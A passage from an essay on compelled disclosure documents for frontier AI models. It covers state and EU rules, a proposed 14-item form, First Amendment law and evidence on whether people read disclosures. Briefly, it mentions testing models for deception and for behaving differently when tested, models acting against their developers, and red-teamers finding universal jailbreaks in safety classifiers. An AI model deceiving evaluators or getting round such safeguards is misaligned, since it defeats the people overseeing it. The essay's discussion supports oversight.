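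Officials in all three states also receive confidential summaries, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its models. In California the developer can specify another reasonable schedule, but in New York and Illinois the agency must agree to any change.

These summaries could warn an official about a model before its public release, but only if the developer happens to send one between finishing the model and releasing it. Suppose a developer starts using a new model internally in early January, releases it in mid-February and sends its next summary at the end of March. The official would read about the risks of internal use six weeks after the release. If the developer had finished the model and sent a summary in December, the official would have had weeks of notice. The summaries are also exempt from public records laws,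 which limits what the official can share with a hospital or a bank.

### Europe's forms and deadlines

The EU requires notice of a model earlier than any of the states. Article 52 of the AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model meets the computing threshold for systemic risk, or the developer knows that it will. The threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Since developers plan large training runs in advance, the Commission could learn of a model months before release. But the notice comes too early to include test results for the finished model, and it does not go to the public.

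The Code's transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form that is much closer to a franchise document. The form, in the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page, marks each item for businesses that build on the model, for the AI Office or for national authorities. Signatories don't have to use the form, but they must have all the information it covers ready when they put the model on the market. They must then keep the documentation up to date and retain old versions for ten years after the model's launch.

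However, the developer mostly keeps the form on file until someone asks for it. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, and may request only the items it strictly needs. Businesses building on the model receive the items meant for them and can ask for more if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limits. The developer normally has at most 14 days to answer. The franchise rule also sets a 14-day period, but there the buyer has the document for 14 days before she can commit herself. A European software company may already have built the model into its product when it asks its question, and then wait up to two weeks for the answer. The public has no right to the form, although the Code encourages developers to consider publishing some of it.

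The main document on risk is the Safety and Security Model Report. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories to the Code must submit it to the AI Office before placing the model on the market, and it covers the model's characteristics and how the developer assessed and reduced systemic risks. The Code sets no minimum time between submission and release, so a developer can submit the report the day before launch and still comply.

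Under the Code's safety chapter, a signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days after that deadline if it first supplies an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. A practical argument for this extension is that a developer may still be writing up tests it has already finished. But the AI Office might then not have the complete report until three weeks after people start using the model. A waiting-period law would have to remove this exception or start the waiting period only when the full report arrived.

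### Late and missing cards

Before any of the state laws took effect, developers decided for themselves when to publish a system card, and some published late or not at all. The California Legislature justified SB 53 partly by finding that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. Lawfare contrasts Anthropic, which voluntarily published detailed documentation, with laboratories such as xAI that did not follow best safety practices.

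| Model | Release | System card | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | August 2024 | Almost three months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025, as an experimental version | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | No card |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
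| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |

Even the developers in this table that published on time did so on launch day, so a hospital would have had no time to patch its systems before attackers got the model.

Developers gave reasons for some of the gaps. Google, for example, described the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental, although the public could already use it. That argument would not work under SB 53, because its definition of deployment has no exception for experimental versions. If the model was above the computing threshold, the law would have required Google to publish a report by 25 March.

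OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need a separate system card because it was not a frontier model. The state laws replace this kind of judgment with a threshold, requiring developers to report on any model whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 operations. Developers have no duty to publish anything about a model below the threshold, however capable it is. Outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a violation unless they know how much computing went into the training.

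The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they built a model, the model itself and its use after release. It found that companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power, and about how people use their models and the effects of that use.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. This probably overstates the decline, because the researchers changed some indicators and added companies, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney to 95 for IBM. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, but IBM was not competing to build the most capable model. Most large frontier developers scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that a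 middling score is enough to avoid the embarrassment of coming last, and that these companies have little incentive to aim higher.

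## What would a fixed-format document for a frontier model contain?

The laws now in force give developers a few headings and leave the rest to them. A legislature that wanted a complete form would have to decide what else to ask, and could borrow from several published templates.

The oldest such format is the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a short document with nine headings, including intended use, training data, evaluation data and metrics. They had narrower systems in mind, such as software that detects smiles in photographs, and worried mainly that a system would work less well for some groups of people than for others. Developers of frontier models still publish cards, but according to the AI Disclosures Project's *I do not think that word means what you think it means* (2025), each major company decides what to disclose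 and the cards follow no common standard.

### What the templates ask for

The later templates differ mostly because they are for different readers. Perault's *AI Model Facts*, published by the venture capital firm a16z, proposes a fact sheet for users that a start-up could produce cheaply. It would have six entries: the date when the model's knowledge ends, its release date, the languages it supports, the location of the company's headquarters, links to the terms of service, and scores on well-established tests.

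The EU's Model Documentation Form collects the information required by Annexes XI and XII of the AI Act for regulators and businesses that build on a model. This includes the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. The text hosted by the Future of Life Institute leaves the extra documentation for models with systemic risk to a separate chapter of the Code of Practice.

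Anthropic's 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* focuses on catastrophic risk. A developer would publish a summary of its tests, the results and the safeguards it had to add. The framework defines catastrophic risk as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, plus serious harm from models that act autonomously against the intentions of their developers and users. Like the state laws, it leaves out cyberattacks that a person directs.

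The longest list is in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, which also covers accidents, near misses and unfinished training runs. It would give governments, other developers and independent experts the material on risks and safeguards, but only governments would receive details of how a developer builds its models. It does not include the general public among the recipients. A developer would have to contribute information to receive any.

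Charnock and colleagues ask about any model used inside the company for sensitive work, such as writing training code or testing other models, even if customers can use it too. A form that covered only unreleased models would let a developer leave out a public model that it also uses to help build the next one.

| Question | Perault | EU form | Anthropic | *Responsible Reporting* | Charnock and colleagues |
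|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Cutoff date only | Yes | No | Governments only | No |
| Computing power | No | Yes | No | Governments only | Share going to internal models |
| Test results | Well-established tests | Separate chapter | Summary | Yes | Tests of AI research skills |
| Dangerous capabilities | No | Separate chapter | Weapons and autonomy | Yes | Large changes, such as in hacking |
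| Safeguards | No | Separate chapter | Yes | Yes | Yes, for internal use |
| Accidents and near misses | No | No | No | Yes | How staff report them |

### A specimen form

The following form has 14 items. Most come from the templates, and the item on outside evaluators is based on the franchise document's list of people to call.

| Item | What the developer enters |
|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Name, version, release date, related models, hosted or open weights |
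| 2. Uses | Intended uses, languages, restrictions |
| 3. Training data | Sources, dates of collection, licences, synthetic data |
| 4. Computing power | Total operations, including later fine-tuning |
| 5. Changes | What the model does much better or worse than its predecessor |
| 6. General tests | Score and method for each test on a set list |
| 7. Dangerous capabilities | Results for hacking, weapons and autonomous action, or "not tested" |
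| 8. Unwanted behaviour | Tests for deception, and for acting differently when the model detects a test |
| 9. Safeguards | What the released version has, and who tried to defeat it |
| 10. Outside evaluators | Names, length and depth of access, freedom to publish |
| 11. Internal use | Tasks, time without supervision, share of changes to training code that a person reviews |
| 12. Incidents | Accidents and near misses since the last document |
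| 13. Omissions | Each redaction, the reason for it, and who holds the full text |
| 14. Signature | Responsible officer, date, later amendments |

The computing figure would help outsiders work out which laws apply to a model. The item on internal use is only a start, because internal work continues between releases and some of it contributes to no particular release. Charnock and colleagues would prefer separate, regular reports on internal use.

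Anthropic described the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview before releasing it, and its 2026 publications on the model provide examples of real answers. The table lists several disclosures that Charnock and colleagues cite and what each leaves unanswered.

| Item | What Anthropic disclosed | Cells still empty |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Dangerous capabilities | A significant leap in hacking ability | Which attacks worked, how often, with what tools |
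| 8. Unwanted behaviour | A 24-hour period of stress tests before wide internal use | Which tests, and what result would have stopped that use |
| 11. Internal use | "Widely used internally during the later stages of its development" | Time without supervision, share of changes reviewed |
| 11. Internal use | Staff became four times as productive on average | How the company measured productivity |

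Anthropic may answer some of these questions elsewhere in its documents, but a fixed form would put each answer beside its question and make any blank obvious. The entry on hacking also shows why the form needs precise questions. The phrase "a significant leap" is accurate and important, but a hospital cannot use it to decide which systems to patch.

### Fixing the method as well as the heading

Two developers can honestly answer the same question on a form and still give figures that shouldn't be compared. Charnock and colleagues note that tests such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which cover AI research and programming, are hard to run reliably and require careful choices of method. One such choice is the harness, the software that presents the task to the model and manages the information it works with. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 programming tasks with a standard harness and 90 with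 one its developer designed for it. If the form asked only for the score, the developer could truthfully enter either number.

The way a tester counts cheating can matter even more. Suppose that in 40 of those 90 successes the model found the answer instead of working it out. A tester who accepts these attempts reports 90%, one who treats them as failures reports 50%, and one who excludes them reports 83%.

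Different readers need different test scores. A business choosing between two developers needs both models tested with the same harness. A security team cares more about the highest score the model can reach, because a capable attacker will also build good tools around it. The form should therefore ask for two scores per test, one with a standard set-up and one with the best set-up the developer has found. Otherwise a developer could advertise the higher score and report the lower one under dangerous capabilities.

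Each score would also need a short record of the method:

- the version of the test and the harness
- the tools the model could use
- the computing power spent on each attempt, and the number of attempts
- whether the safeguards were switched on
- how the tester counted cheating
- who ran the test

Computing power belongs on this list because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a model that uses more of it while answering can do far more than one would expect from its training alone.

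California already has a law that fixes the headings but little else. AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data covering 12 topics. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary groups the data for its systems into broad sources: public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and synthetic data. According to the summary, collection began around 2018. A reader cannot tell from those groups alone what went into one model and not another.

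Someone would have to choose the standard method, and experts may not agree on one. Guha and colleagues warn that there is no technical consensus on standards and metrics for trustworthy AI, and no clear path to one. A legislature could begin by requiring developers to state their method, which does not depend on consensus, and prescribe a method only for tests that have an established one. The first forms would be harder to compare, but readers could at least see why two scores differed.

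### Can the form stay useful?

A good test may not stay informative for long. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but note that the most capable models may be close to the top of both scales. If a statute named the tests, the legislature would have to keep amending it. The statute could instead name the ability, such as breaking into computer networks, and let an agency or standards body update the list of tests. That body would need the expertise to maintain the list, so the scheme would cost more than it first appears. A test that no longer ranks models still has some value. If every new model scores 98% on a hacking test, a hospital has reason to worry about all of them.

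Developers may also focus on what the form asks for and neglect what it omits. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies could treat their list as the most they need to report. They also cite a concern from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely, since they might have to report what they find. Requiring developers to write "not tested" gives them less reason to avoid a test, but only if that test is on the list.

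Even a sensible item can lead to empty compliance. A developer can raise the share of training-code changes that a person reviews by hiring more reviewers, or by telling existing reviewers to approve changes faster. Charnock and colleagues ask how the reviewers work, which makes the second option harder to hide but does not rule it out. They also expect comparison between developers to work both ways, since a developer might want to look best in class, or might point to a rival with weaker controls and do nothing. I would not assume that the better effect will be stronger, particularly if customers choose models mainly on price and ability.

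Some answers in the document would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between alignment practices (how a company trains a model to behave) and safeguards that catch particular violations. A description of the training will rarely reveal a specific weakness, but a description of the monitoring software might. They suggest publishing a summary and sending the sensitive details to regulators and trusted evaluators through secure channels.

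Private sharing of this kind has already helped testers find flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found ways around them, including universal jailbreaks, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found new vulnerabilities. A public form would not have allowed either exercise, because the testers needed access that no company would give the public.

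The specimen form could therefore have a confidential annex. In the public version, each redacted item would keep its number and heading, and the developer would choose a reason from a fixed list. Readers could then count how often each developer redacted a given item. The list of reasons matters because a broad reason could cover too much. Anthropic would require companies to identify and briefly justify redactions, but would let them withhold "confidential business information" as well as trade secrets and security details. A company could call most facts about how it trains a model confidential business information. With an annex, the agency would also have to do more than record a date, because it would be storing documents that criminals and foreign governments would like to steal.

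The form will become outdated as new risks appear that it doesn't cover. The AI Disclosures Project argues that disclosure standards should start with a minimal set and grow, as accounting rules did after the stock market crash of 1929. Those rules developed over decades, but frontier developers release new models every few months. A legislature could force revisions by giving the form an expiry date.

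A completed form can go out of date even sooner. Perault would require an update when a developer knows that a material entry has changed or is wrong. For internal use, Charnock and colleagues propose a new report after every significant change and at least every 90 days, with a short confirmation if little has changed. They concede that frequent changes could tempt developers to rush the reports.

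Perault's main objection is cost. He argues that because companies face penalties for errors, they need lawyers and compliance staff to check every entry, which a large company can afford more easily than a start-up. This is a good reason to keep the form short and to exempt small companies, as Anthropic's framework does, though a computing threshold already excludes most of them.

### What a state may compel a company to say

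Some of the specimen's items might not survive a First Amendment challenge in an American court. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, including when the speaker is a company. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards of review, including strict scrutiny and the *Central Hudson* test. Under strict scrutiny, the usual standard when a law dictates what someone must say, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. The *Central Hudson* test, which applies to commercial speech, is less demanding and requires that the law directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

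The *Zauderer* standard is the most lenient. It allows the state to compel commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive it, but judges disagree about when it applies. Some would limit it to correcting misleading advertising. Courts have also refused to apply it to cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. A required statement that a model may cause a catastrophe would face the same difficulty.

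In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate content in categories set by the state, including hate speech, racism and misinformation. The court held that the law compelled companies to express views on contested political subjects, so the reports were not commercial speech and strict scrutiny applied. But it suggested that a state could require companies to publish their existing moderation policies.

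Keeping the disclosures confidential does not avoid the problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a requirement for online services to assess the risks their products posed to children. As Perault notes, it held that the First Amendment also limits what the government can require companies to tell it in private. He concludes that a duty to speculate about future AI risks would fail for the same reasons.

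A ruling on climate disclosure partly supports his conclusion, but also protects much of the specimen form. On 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court treated those figures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. It found two other duties probably unconstitutional: reporting the emissions of suppliers and customers, and publishing assessments of climate-related financial risk. The risk assessments required predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject.

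The ruling is preliminary, and the panel split 2–1. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge would also have blocked the requirement to disclose a company's own emissions, reasoning that facts do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful.

If courts treat AI in the same way, requirements to disclose computing power, test scores and the names of evaluators look fairly safe, since these are facts about the developer's own product and conduct, as is an answer of "not tested". Estimating how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe requires a prediction, so a state would do better to ask which tests the developer ran and what happened. The risk summaries that California, New York and Illinois require fall somewhere between fact and prediction. A state can argue that it only asks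 a developer to publish conclusions it has already reached, but the developer can reply that the law made it carry out the assessment.

Developers could find it hard to report what customers do with a model, just as companies find it hard to report the emissions of their suppliers and customers. The developer of a hosted model at least has its own usage records, but a developer that has published its model's weights would often have to guess.

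Courts are more lenient towards disclosures that inform a commercial transaction, but the people with most to lose from a dangerous model may never buy anything from its developer. A legislature that presented the form only as a warning to hospitals and banks could therefore weaken its legal case for requiring it. It would be safer to also show that the same facts help customers choose a model. In the climate case, the court accepted the state's interest in cutting emissions alongside its interest in informing investors.

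The pending challenge to AB 2013 will test this reasoning on an AI law. xAI sued in the Central District of California in late 2025, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets and is too vague. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. In the order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he reasoned that the summaries help the public decide whether to use xAI's model or another, and so are probably commercial speech. He applied the *Central Hudson* standard rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* standard, and left open whether the law demands more than necessary. The trade-secret claim failed at this stage because xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains.

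xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of the company's position and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. But one of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, Popular AI reports. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and developers must still post their summaries. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for xAI during the case, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company could also endanger the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

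## How many recipients read disclosure documents?

Most people do not read legally required disclosures or online contracts. The evidence for this is strong for software licences and privacy policies, but there is much less for franchise disclosures. None of the studies discussed here covers an AI developer's system card, so any conclusion about AI is an inference from how people treat other documents.

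What each researcher measured also matters, because a person can open a document without reading it, read it without understanding it, or understand it without changing her plans. Some researchers recorded only whether people opened a page, and others scored the difficulty of a text without involving any readers.

### Franchise buyers

Franchise buyers do not always read the disclosure document in full, according to several of the 25 regulators, lawyers, trade associations and franchisors that GAO interviewed for its 2023 report. These buyers ought to be careful readers, since each is about to make a large investment, receives her own copy and has at least two weeks to study it.

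That is a weaker claim than saying buyers rarely read the document. A buyer who studies the fee tables but skips the section on trademarks has not read it in full, though she may have used her time well. GAO did not count readers, and it warned that its interviews could not be generalised to all franchisees.

The people GAO interviewed gave several reasons for skipping the document. One is its length. The seven documents GAO examined ran from 300 to 700 pages, including the contract and other attachments, so a buyer would have to read 50 pages a day to finish the longest in two weeks. Another is that many buyers do not speak English as their first language. Some buyers rely instead on brokers or salespeople, who are paid only if the sale goes through and so have little reason to point out the worst parts of the document.

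Some buyers may not absorb even the cover page. The Franchise Rule requires that page to mention an FTC guide for prospective buyers. In eight of GAO's nine discussion groups, franchisees said they had not used the guide and were generally unaware of it. Some may have seen the reference and forgotten it by the time GAO asked. Still, a legislature should not assume that people will notice something just because it is on the first page.

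*Are Franchisees Well-Informed?*, Emerson and Benoliel's review of older surveys, reports that most franchisees in one American survey had ignored the disclosure documents before investing, and that most had not consulted a lawyer before signing. Morrison published that survey, conducted by post among 307 franchisees in four industries, in 1996. It is the review's main American evidence against the argument that stronger franchise laws are unnecessary because buyers already read the documents, compare brands and consult a specialist lawyer.

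The review gives no percentage for either finding. For the claim about disclosure documents, it cites Morrison's survey with "cf.", which lawyers use when a source supports a point only indirectly. Morrison was studying job satisfaction and may have asked a somewhat different question. The survey is 30 years old, and the FTC has since rewritten the rule.

Other surveys in the review cover how many chains buyers considered. One found that 61 American franchisees had examined about three chains on average before choosing. In another, most of 169 British franchisees had seriously considered only one or two. Nobody could study the hundreds of franchise contracts on the market, so Emerson and Benoliel set an unreasonable standard when they contrast the American figure with that total. Still, a fixed format is mainly useful for comparing documents, and a buyer who considers only one brand doesn't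 get that benefit.

Emerson and Benoliel blame inexperience more than laziness. Only 20% of the franchisees in Morrison's survey had owned a business before. A novice may not know which risks to look for and has trouble telling which pages matter. Franchisors often prefer novices because they are easier to control, so the typical recipient of a franchise disclosure document is badly equipped to use it. Professional advice helps only if the adviser knows the field. In a survey of 380 British franchisees, most of those who had taken advice were convinced their advisers knew little about franchising.

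All these surveys covered only people who had bought a franchise. They left out anyone who read the document, disliked what they found and decided not to buy, though these are the people it helped most. The surveys therefore probably understate how many recipients read the document.

### How hard the text is

Benoliel and Zheng (2018), in *Are Disclosures Readable?*, tested the text itself. They collected 523 franchise disclosure documents that franchisors had filed in Wisconsin in 2016 and 2017, with an average length of 251 pages. They then scored item 12 of each, which covers the buyer's territory and whether the franchisor may open competing outlets nearby. They used the Gunning Fog Index, which estimates how many years of education a reader needs to understand a text the first time:

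Fog score = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

A text with 30 words per sentence and 20% long words scores 0.4 × (30 + 20) = 20. The average score for item 12 was 20.36, which implies more schooling than a master's degree usually takes. Benoliel and Zheng cite a survey in which most franchisees had at most a community college education, or about 14 years of schooling. Even the easiest document in the sample scored 14.67.

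One sentence, from the phone accessory chain Cellairis, ran to 154 words. It means roughly that if Cellairis buys a similar chain, or a similar chain buys Cellairis, the other chain's shops can open next door to a franchisee's, even if the franchisee loses sales. Someone buying a franchise would want to know that, and could easily miss it in the original.

But the index is crude. It counts "franchisee" and "territory" as difficult words, although anyone buying a franchise soon learns them. Halving the sentence length in the example above would lower the score from 20 to 14, even with equally difficult words. Benoliel and Zheng also changed many semicolons to commas before scoring, so a list counted as one long sentence even if a reader could follow it easily. They removed tables, and did not test the items containing the fee tables, which buyers may find easier. Most importantly, the scores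 don't measure buyers' understanding, because Benoliel and Zheng did not ask any buyers to read a document and answer questions about it.

Longer documents were harder to read, and so were those from smaller chains. Benoliel and Zheng suggest that small franchisors may offer worse terms and hide them in complicated sentences. But small companies may instead hire cheaper lawyers or copy old contracts, and the readability scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

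The high scores are more troubling because the Franchise Rule already requires plain English and short sentences. It does not define "short", and in 80% of the documents the average sentence in item 12 was longer than 25 words. Benoliel and Zheng propose a numerical limit, penalties and random checks. An AI disclosure law could adopt the limit fairly easily, since an agency can count words by computer without judging whether a document is true. A developer could comply by splitting long sentences into short ones that are just as obscure, but the limit would still prevent sentences of 154 words.

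### Software licences

Online, researchers can observe whether people open a document instead of asking them. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, the contract that sets out what a buyer may do with the software.

Those figures come from the final version, published in 2014. The 2009 working paper by Bakos and colleagues used a smaller sample of 66 companies but describes the method in more detail. The data covered January 2007 and came from American households that had agreed to install a program recording every web page they visited. Because many visitors to a software company's site do not intend to buy anything, the researchers used several definitions of a shopping visit. The table gives the results for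 companies that charged for their software.

| Definition of a shopping visit | Visits | Visits in which someone opened the licence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed at least two pages | 120,545 | 55 | 0.05% |
| Viewed at least five pages | 67,769 | 50 | 0.07% |
| Started to pay | 5,509 | 5 | 0.09% |

Combining each person's visits over the month raises the highest figure to 0.17%. Under any of these definitions, almost nobody looked.

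People who opened the licence rarely read it. In the broadest group, the median time on the page was 29 seconds, long enough to read about 120 words at a normal speed, while the average licence had 2,277 words.

In the same study, 6 of the 49 shoppers who opened a licence over the month (12%) went on to start a payment, compared with 9% of those who did not open one. Licences do not seem to have deterred many buyers, but six people are far too few to support a conclusion.

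Bakos and colleagues wanted to test the "informed minority" argument, which economists and judges have used against regulating standard contracts. If enough buyers read the terms and refuse bad ones, a seller who cannot tell readers from non-readers has to offer everyone good terms. To see how many readers are enough, suppose that 1,000 people would buy a program for $50, and that better terms would cost the seller $10 a copy, or $10,000 in total. The seller loses $50 for each reader who leaves because the terms are bad, so 200 readers, a fifth of all buyers, would have to leave to make the better terms worthwhile.

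That example is invented, but Bakos and colleagues made a similar estimate from the price of software support, which was typically about 20% of the product's price. They concluded that a seller would do better to lose every customer who read the licence than to include support for every customer. They added that other pressures, such as a company's reputation, could still keep its terms fair.

The study probably understates interest in licence terms in some ways. It excluded sites that made buyers click "I agree" beside the licence, and it could not detect people who had learned about the terms from a friend or a review. The households had also agreed to let a company record their browsing, so they may have been less wary of fine print than most people. But the study probably overstates interest too, because it counted anyone who stayed on the licence page for more than a second as a reader.

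The products were also cheap, with a median price of $64 for a company's main program. Skipping a ten-minute contract for a $64 purchase may be rational, but a hospital buying an AI system might not do the same. Shoppers opened the licence slightly more often when they had more reason for suspicion. They did so in 0.14% of visits to providers of free software, about three times the rate for companies that charged.

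### Privacy policies

Experiments with privacy policies also test what people notice. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Participants could accept its privacy policy with one click or open it first. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which included two test clauses. One let NameDrop share users' data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and the other required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Ninety-eight percent of participants missed these clauses.

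The participants were undergraduates, who might be unusually careless, so *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) repeated the experiment with 500 people aged 50 and over. This time the terms required users to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ".

| Participants | Accepted the privacy policy unopened | Average time on the policy, if opened | Average time on the terms | Accepted the terms |
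|---|---|---|---|---|
| 543 undergraduates | 74% | 73 seconds | 51 seconds | 93% |
| 500 people aged 50 and over | 77.6% | About 70 seconds | 81 seconds | 83.4% |

At a normal speed, the privacy policy takes about half an hour to read and the terms about 16 minutes. The typical participant spent less time than the averages, because a few slow readers raised them. Half of the undergraduates spent 14 seconds or less on the terms.

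Some participants who accepted the terms may have noticed the demand for a kidney but assumed that no court would enforce it. Participants also had little at stake, because they were filling in a survey and could expect to delete their accounts afterwards. But in the first experiment, people who refused the terms had spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who accepted. Reading may have led them to refuse, or cautious people may be more likely both to read terms and to refuse them.

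The experiment with older adults also shows why surveys can overstate reading. The article cites a survey in which 65% of people over 50 said they read privacy policies, yet more than three-quarters of the experiment's participants accepted one without opening it. If franchisees exaggerate in the same way, fewer read the disclosure document than say they do. Surveys of franchisees also leave out people who read the document and decided not to buy, which understates the share of recipients who read it. Nobody has measured which error is larger.

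Length is only part of the reason people don't read privacy policies. Obar (2016), in a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, wrote that participants saw the policies as a nuisance to get past before using the service they wanted. One called it "a hassle to deal with a massive amount of boring pages". Obar doubted that shorter or simpler policies would help much unless people also had a reason to care. He compared privacy policies with tax returns, which millions of Canadians complete every year because the law requires it and they can get help.

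Shortening a document can still make people more likely to read it. The 2022 article describes a 2013 experiment by Steinfeld in which almost 80% of 64 participants agreed to a policy without clicking the link to it. Another group saw the 451-word policy directly on the screen and spent close to a minute on it, about half the time needed to read it properly. The undergraduates spent about as long on NameDrop's terms, but that was only 5% of the time those terms required.

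On average, people in these experiments spent about a minute on a text, whatever its length. This suggests that designers should put the most important facts in the first 200 words or so and display them without requiring a click, though many readers would still spend less than a minute on them.

### Whether compulsory disclosure can be repaired

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider take results like these as evidence that compulsory disclosure fails as a method of regulation. Their 2011 article *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, as Benoliel and Zheng summarise it, describes a "quantity problem". Forms grow so long that companies struggle to organise them, while recipients do not read them and could not analyse so much information if they did. The problem gets worse as new laws add disclosures, because the same person receives documents about her mortgage, her medical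 care, her privacy and the products she buys.

This criticism is harder to answer than a complaint about bad drafting, because if a legislature shortens one form, its recipients still have all the others to read. A lawmaker who adds an item usually has a good reason for it, but never sees the total amount recipients are asked to read. The specimen AI form described earlier has 14 items, each defensible, and a dozen more would be easy to justify.

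Benoliel and Zheng are more optimistic that disclosures can be improved. They agree that disclosures are often too long, but they argue that clearer writing saves readers time and encourages them to start reading. The NameDrop results count against this view, because most participants accepted the privacy policy without opening it, and clear writing can only help someone who opens the document. It would matter more for a franchise buyer, who has a strong reason to open the disclosure document but may give up partway through.

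In *The No-Reading Problem* (2014), Ayres and Schwartz concede that expecting consumers to read whole contracts is unworkable, but they still propose a form of disclosure. Sellers could enforce a term that is both unexpected and unfavourable only if they had put it in a warning box with a standard border. The box would list the most important of these terms first and leave out terms that are as good as consumers expect.

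The box suits readers with little attention to give, because they might get through a few surprises in one minute. Companies also have a reason to list their surprising terms, since any they leave out become unenforceable. An AI disclosure document mostly contains facts about a model rather than terms a court could refuse to enforce, so the law would need a different penalty for omissions. Someone would also have to find out what readers expect, and a single box could not serve readers with different expectations well. A customer may be surprised that a new model is worse than the old one at arithmetic, while a bank's security team may be surprised only by what the model can do to a network.

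Surprises that companies hide in fine print may harm even people who never read it. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) found across four studies that clauses consumers had not read at signing affected them later, when they discovered the deception.

### What to expect for AI documents

The way a document reaches people affects whether they open it. A franchisor has to deliver its document to a specific buyer who is about to sign, but an AI developer would post its document on a public website and wait 14 days. A person signing up for a chatbot would have to look for the document, as software shoppers had to look for the licence. Most users of a hosted model will probably behave like those shoppers, and the wait gives them no new reason to look.

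Even so, a tiny share of users can be a lot of people. If a model has 100 million users and one in 1,000 opens the document, the document gets 100,000 visits. The software study suggests that most of those visitors would leave within a minute.

Business customers are harder to predict. A company that plans to build its main product on a model has more at stake than a shopper buying a $64 program, and it may employ lawyers and engineers to examine suppliers. It is more like a franchise buyer, though usually more experienced, and the evidence on franchise buyers is the weakest. Security teams, researchers and journalists are the least comparable to the people studied, because none of these studies looked at people who read documents as part of their job. A legislator should not apply the one-in-1,000 figure to a hospital's security staff, who have a professional reason to read about a model's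 hacking ability, although they also receive warnings from many other sources.

The studies are also old. The software data are from 2007, and the NameDrop survey of older adults took place in 2017. Readers can now ask an AI system to summarise a 250-page document or find every item marked "not tested", which removes much of the work. But the indifference Obar described could still keep them from asking, and a summary can leave out the sentence they need.

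A disclosure law could at least produce better evidence of readership than the Franchise Rule has. The developer hosts the document, so the law could require the developer to report how many people opened the page, how many downloaded the file and how many did so before release. These counts could overstate readership, because automated programs also visit web pages and people may download a file without reading it. To measure understanding, an agency could give the document to a sample of business customers and security staff and ask them a few factual questions, such as whether the developer had tested its safeguards in any language other than English. If most of them could not find the answers, the agency would know it had to change the form.

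## Can a document that few people read still be useful?

A disclosure document that almost no customers read could still protect people in four ways. A small number of careful buyers might force the developer to treat everyone well. Journalists, evaluators or rating services might read the document and summarize it for others. The developer might behave better because it has to write the document. Software might also read the document for customers. All four have some support from other industries, but under conditions that AI does not always meet.

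### A few careful buyers

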